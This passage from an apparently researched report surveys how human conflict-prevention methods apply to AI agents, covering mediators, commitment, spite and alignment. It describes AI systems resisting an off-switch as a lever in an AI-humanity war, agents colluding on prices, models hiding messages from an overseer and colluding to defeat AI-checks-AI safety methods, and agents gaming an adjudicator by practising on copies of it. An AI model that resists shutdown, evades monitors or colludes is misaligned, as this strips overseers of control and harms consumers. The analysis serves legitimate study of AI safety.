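The habits that models inherit can also cause conflict. Hammond and colleagues list vengefulness, self-serving ideas of fairness and the "fixed-pie error", the mistaken belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss. A landlord who makes this error assumes that the tenant cares as much about the length of the lease as he does, so he never thinks of trading lease length for parking. If a model made the same error, a mediator could help it in the same way, by pointing out the trade, so inherited faults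 can also support the overlap.

But training on human writing is only the first stage of a model's training. Companies then train models to complete tasks and follow instructions, and customers stop using the ones that do badly. Models trained on much the same text can behave very differently. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit the successful strategies of earlier ones. Agents running on Claude cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout. Those using GPT-4 started at around 70 per cent and declined, and those using Gemini were often below 60 per cent.

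These models are old, and newer ones might rank differently, but the spread makes behaviour hard to predict from the training text. Later training may also erode human habits. Without any arrangement, the newer models in Tewolde and colleagues' games cooperated much less than the older GPT-4o. A method that relies on a habit could stop working after an update, and its users might not notice until a deal had failed.

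### One tool for people and their agents

When two AI agents bargain for two people, any dispute between the agents is also a dispute between the people. Forethought, which studies how society could handle the arrival of advanced AI, expects AI to make deals much easier to find, settle and check. Its *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes tools that could serve both the people and the agents.

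In one sketch of automated negotiation, each person tells an AI delegate what they want. The delegates talk through a neutral mediator that is told both sides' secrets but doesn't pass them on. Each delegate then brings its person a proposal and explains why it would be hard to get more.

Another idea is cheap arbitration by an AI. The parties would name the AI adjudicator in their contract and confirm its interpretation of the terms before signing. If they later had a dispute, the adjudicator would collect evidence, explain its decision and release money held in escrow. A party that disagreed with the decision could pay a small fee for a deeper automated review or a larger fee for a review by human auditors, and could ultimately go to court.

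Company A could let an AI auditor read its confidential records and answer questions about its compliance that A and company B had agreed on. The auditor would also report any attempt to mislead it, and would then delete A's data.

None of these tools depends on whether a person or a delegate is on the other end, so work on disputes between people should help with disputes between delegates, and vice versa. The arbitration body AAA-ICDR has already released an early version, an AI arbitrator that so far handles only construction disputes argued entirely through documents (Faegre Drinker, *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions*, 2026). Two companies' agents could presumably submit such documents as easily as their lawyers do.

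Forethought acknowledges that high-stakes negotiation needs better security than anyone can now provide, and that nobody knows how to make sure a delegate serves its principal's real interests instead of flattering the principal. It also acknowledges that, because of impossibility results like Myerson and Satterthwaite's, parties will sometimes gain by lying to the mediator. It suggests starting with small matters, such as the temperature of an office.

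A harder problem for the argument is that a tool can be safe with people and unsafe with AI agents. Suppose an adjudicator wrongly accepts one false claim in 1,000 because of how it happens to be worded. A person who makes a few claims in a lifetime will probably never find such a wording. An agent that can practise on a copy of the adjudicator 10,000 times will find about ten. A successful trial with human users is therefore weak evidence that the tool will be safe with agents, even though the two kinds of dispute look the same.

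### Copies, public code and simulation

The main argument against the overlap is that people designed these methods around human limits, which AI agents may not share. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) survey routes to cooperation that also make sense for people, such as dealing with the same partner repeatedly, and others that seem far-fetched for people but may suit software.

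One of these is about copies. Two people may rent the same AI agent from the same company, so the agent meets a near-copy of itself. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma described at the beginning, and the agent thinks the copy will make the same choice as it does with probability *r*. If the agent cooperates, it gets 2 if the copy also cooperates and nothing otherwise, so it can expect 2*r*. If it defects, it gets 1 if the copy also defects and 3 otherwise, so it can expect *r* + 3(1 − *r*) = 3 − 2*r*. Cooperating looks better when *r* is above three-quarters.

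This reasoning follows from evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges an action by what it could expect after learning that it had taken that action. The reasoning fails under causal decision theory, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice and defecting earns one more point whatever the copy does. Philosophers have argued about this since 1969. A developer's choice of training method may determine which theory a particular agent acts on, even if no one has thought about the question. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite one learning method that tends to produce agents that act on causal decision theory and several that can lead to cooperation with copies.

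They also imagine two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Each fund values a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units and a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both clean streets, each gets 30,000 units. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000, because it values the other's donation too. But a fund that cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000, so without some arrangement both clean streets. If AI systems with public code ran the funds, each could give to the climate on condition that the other's code did the same.

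An agent might also simulate its partner before dealing with it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) proves that this can help both sides when the only obstacle is that one doesn't trust the other. It also shows that in some games the possibility of simulation leaves both worse off.

These abilities reduce the overlap less than they seem to, because many are stronger versions of something people already do. Donors often promise to match each other's gifts, which is the charitable funds' solution without the code. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a form of disarmament in which players take turns giving up options, each checking the other's last step before taking the next. Governments have scrapped warheads this way, and AI agents could do it by adding code that rules out certain moves. In both cases the players have to arrange the steps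 so that neither gains by stopping partway, which isn't always possible.

These abilities also depend on access to the other agent's model. A company that treats its model as a trade secret won't let a competitor's agent simulate it, and even someone who has all of a trained model's weights can't tell what it will do by reading them. For now, two agents from different companies mostly know as little about each other as two strangers do.

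### What software lacks

The other main argument against the overlap is that AI agents lack some of the things these methods rely on between people. People make more credible threats when they are visibly angry or have staked their reputation with voters or union members, but an AI agent has no temper and no voters or members to answer to. Soldiers on both sides of a war may spare civilians because they recognise the same rule and expect the enemy to follow it, but AI agents from different developers may share few customs.

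If so, methods that rely on emotions, audiences or shared norms won't work between AI agents. That is probably right for the methods in their original form, but something else might serve the same purpose. Losing a deposit penalises an agent's principal for backing down, much as angry members penalise a union leader. Principals may also have audiences. A government that has announced that its agent will not accept less than 60 per cent will be embarrassed if the agent accepts 50.

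Some of these losses may be welcome, because an audience makes it harder to back down from a threat, even a foolish one.

Shared norms are harder to replace. Two developers could write the same rules into their agents, but they would have to foresee the situations in which the agents would need them. Norms that spread through gossip can also be fragile. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which players on a network hear about each other's defections and punish them. In simulations, a gradual change in conditions could suddenly switch the whole network from full cooperation to none. The model isn't specific to software, so people who rely on gossip may face the same risk.

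### Would capable systems need help?

Even if human methods for preventing conflict would work between AI systems, the systems might not need them. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) sets out what has to be true for work specifically on AI conflict to be worthwhile. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most of what people can.

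Their first condition is that such systems will not always avoid conflict that harms people. The systems may be unable to avoid it, or the conflict may not be bad for them. For instance, training might produce a spiteful system, which gains from another's loss.

Spite shrinks the range of deals that both sides would accept, and enough of it leaves none. In the example of the territory worth 100, war leaves A with 45 and B with 30 on average. Suppose each side subtracts *s* times the other's payoff from its own. A then accepts a share *x* if *x* − *s*(100 − *x*) is at least 45 − 30*s*, and B accepts it if (100 − *x*) − *sx* is at least 30 − 45*s*. Both therefore accept any share from (45 + 70*s*)/(1 + *s*) to (70 + 45*s*)/(1 + *s*). With no spite, this range is 25 wide. If each side cares half as much about hurting the other as about helping itself, the range runs from about 53 to 62. At *s*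 = 1 it shrinks to a single point. Beyond that no deal exists, and a mediator or contract could help only by changing the payoffs.

The opposite view is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will be extremely good at cooperating with each other and will find efficient deals unaided. Allan Dafoe, lead author on the Cooperative AI agenda, called this the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". One argument for it is that conflict wastes resources, so a clever system has a reason to look for alternatives. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that parties with conditional commitments and verifiable disclosure can in principle avoid this waste. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, the weaker models were the ones that had trouble using a mediator.

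In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton treats the question as a version of Fearon's puzzle about war. Part of the answer is that some losses aren't caused by a lack of intelligence. Myerson and Satterthwaite's buyer and seller lose sales even when they bargain as well as possible, and the two systems that each locked in a demand for 60 per cent were taking a sensible gamble. Greater intelligence alone would not prevent these losses. Each pair would need a device, which somebody would have to build and persuade both sides to use.

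Clifton and colleagues point to two obstacles. While several powerful systems are still competing early on, a system may find it risky to adopt technology that makes it more transparent or more tightly bound by its commitments than its rivals. Reliable commitment and disclosure may also be too hard to compute. The hypothesis is therefore most plausible for mature systems that already share trusted infrastructure and least plausible when systems first meet, which is also when they could make irreversible commitments.

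Trustworthy AI assistants could do much of this research faster than people, which is a good reason to postpone questions that can wait. But once a developer has built a system that can't make or check commitments, it may be too late to reconsider how that system should bargain.

### When alignment is not enough

The second condition concerns intent alignment, which means that an AI system tries to do what its overseers want. Clifton and colleagues think that intent alignment may not be sufficient for preventing the conflicts that overseers don't want, and that it may not be necessary either. If it were both, researchers could simply work on intent alignment.

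Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example of why good intentions may not be enough. Two AI agents each provide half of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker half, and people care only about its overall quality. Each agent's payoff is that overall quality plus a bonus, which is 4 for the agent that chooses the lower quality, or 2 each if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10, and the other then gains by dropping to 5. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0.

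This is a relabelled traveller's dilemma. Each agent's payoff is never more than 4 away from what people want, and a finer scale of quality could make that gap arbitrarily small relative to the whole range, but the service is still worthless. The table can also describe two agents perfectly aligned with two groups of people whose wishes differ slightly, which is more likely in a market.

Clifton and colleagues suggest other ways things could go wrong. Developers might lock in a design that can't solve commitment problems. An AI system might unintentionally distort its overseers' preferences while advising them. Or a catastrophe might leave the overseers unable to correct a system that has misunderstood them.

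The other possibility is that intent alignment is unnecessary, because developers could make a system less prone to conflict even if they failed to give it the goals they intended. They could avoid training that rewards the system for beating others. Suppose a developer trains two agents and keeps the one with the higher score. An agent that scores 50 while holding its rival to 40 is kept, but one that scores 70 and lets its rival reach 75 is not. Selecting agents by how much they score, rather than by whether they outscore a rival, would remove this reward for spite, whatever other goals they had learned.

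Clifton and colleagues accept that these are possibilities and that the disagreement is about how likely they are. There is little evidence on this so far. Experiments with language models show that agents following their instructions can end up in wasteful conflict, but the experimenters usually told the agents to maximise their own scores.

### Conflict that principals want

Work on AI systems can only be expected to prevent unendorsed conflict. Clifton and colleagues define this as conflict that results from decisions that none of the systems' human principals would endorse after appropriate reflection. They admit that it is hard to specify what such reflection involves.

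Suppose two companies' purchasing agents exchange threats until both firms lose a supplier they could have shared. Both managers are appalled, so the conflict is unendorsed, and better-designed agents might have avoided it. Now suppose a government orders its AI agents to disable a neighbour's power grid because it wants the neighbour's territory. Making the agents better at cooperating would change little, because they are already doing what their principal wants. If an agent made peace instead, the government could replace it with one that obeyed.

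To prevent the attack, someone has to change what the government wants, what it expects to gain, or who runs it. Sanctions, alliances and voters can all do this. These ordinary methods of preventing conflict between people remain necessary however well AI agents learn to bargain.

The two kinds of conflict overlap in practice. A leader may order an attack because he wrongly thinks the other side is weak, and regret it once he learns the truth. He would not have endorsed the attack on reflection, so an honest estimate from an AI adviser could have helped. The definition also leaves out any conflict that one principal wants and the other doesn't, which includes most invasions.

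### War between AI and humanity

One test of the overlap is conflict between people and AI systems, to which the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humanity. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have almost no reason to bargain.

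Goldstein argues that the usual causes of war would be especially strong between people and AI. Nobody knows how to turn a model's exam results into its chance of winning a war, and there would be no earlier wars to learn from. He recognises that this uncertainty alone would not make the two sides disagree about the likely outcome. But they might also analyse the same evidence differently, and people who regard AI as a docile tool may put their own chance of victory at 100 per cent.

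The commitment problem arises because AI systems may quickly become much stronger, so people can't rely on a bargain that a stronger system would want to reopen. Some likely disputes are also about power itself. If people demand an off-switch, an AI system that accepts one becomes weaker in every later dispute, much as Finland would have been if it had given up its islands.

Goldstein's most original point is about the limits that keep some wars from becoming total. He models these limits with a stag hunt between the two sides.

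| | AI wages total war | AI wages limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity wages total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **Humanity wages limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides prefer a limited war, but restraint is worthwhile only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to show restraint too. In human wars, each side can expect this because both have similar things to lose. An army may spare the enemy's cities in the hope that the enemy will spare its own. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may be in the middle of human cities. In this case, the explanation of conflict applies well to AI systems, but an important human method of limiting war loses the similarity between enemies that made it work.

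Some of Goldstein's remedies are meant to restore that likeness. People could give AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, or publish a list that matches each human city to a computing cluster of equal value. He also proposes better measurement of what AI systems can do, limits on their growth, and property rights that would let them gain by trading with people. These proposals can conflict. He suggests building AI systems in many different ways so that they find it hard to unite, but this would also make it harder to reach a binding agreement with them, because no one could commit on behalf of them all.

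A contrary essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, argues that power-seeking agents with different goals overwhelmingly end up helping, avoiding or ignoring each other, as species do in nature, and that there is no reason to expect otherwise between people and AGI. Goldstein thinks the pattern could differ because peace between people depends on slow changes in power, long experience of one another and recognisable limits, all of which may be missing between people and AGI.

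His argument would be stronger if he gave some idea of how large the shift in power would be. By Powell's condition, a shift prevents a deal only if it is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. A war between humanity and its computers could destroy most of what both depend on, so they might save a lot by avoiding it.

### Cooperation against outsiders

Cooperation between agents, which this report has so far treated as the goal, can itself be dangerous. Collusion is cooperation, usually secret, at somebody else's expense, and the same methods that support other cooperation can support it. The hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also cooperating.

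Price collusion is the classic case, and Tewolde and colleagues' traveller's dilemma in effect tested it in language models. Each seller earned 2 points if both asked the lowest price and 5 if both asked the highest. Converted back into points, the models' average scores were about 2.2 with no arrangement, 3.1 when they dealt with each other repeatedly, 4.0 with a mediator they could delegate to and 4.1 with a contract. Mediators and contracts, which worked best against conflict, also raised prices the most.

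The models saw only neutral labels, so the result doesn't show that they would knowingly break competition law. Hammond and colleagues could cite only a few studies of collusion between language models. In one, by Fish and colleagues, agents built on GPT-4 settled on prices above the competitive level in a simulated market, although nobody had told them to collude.

The best evidence from a real market involves simpler software, the pricing algorithms that German petrol stations began to adopt widely in 2017. A study by Assad and colleagues, as described by Hammond and colleagues, found that profit margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two stations and by 9 per cent across all markets with competition. In a two-station market, a margin of 10 cents a litre would have risen to 12.8 cents. Algorithms could also raise margins by predicting demand better, but the larger rise in two-station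 markets fits collusion, because two sellers can keep prices up more easily than ten.

Monitoring what agents write to each other may not be enough to stop them from colluding. Motwani and colleagues asked language models to hide a message in ordinary text so that another model could read it without an equally capable overseer noticing. GPT-4 succeeded 26 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 18 per cent, although neither had been trained for it. Collusion also threatens safety methods in which one AI system checks another's work, since these fail if the two systems cooperate.

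Researchers have tried some countermeasures, but mostly in narrow economic settings. Hammond and colleagues cite work in which limiting sellers to a coarser set of prices made collusion harder, and other work in which intervening in how the algorithms learned reduced it.

Tools for preventing conflict help a few parties trust each other, and those parties can use that trust against outsiders. Forethought warns that confidential tools in particular could help with price-fixing, crime and even coups. Governments and companies can use the parties' data for surveillance if it is too open, but complete privacy can conceal a cartel. For commercial deals, the AI auditor that Forethought sketches might avoid both problems. An auditor that can tell company B whether company A has kept an agreement, without revealing A's records, could also tell a competition authority whether the agreement fixes prices.
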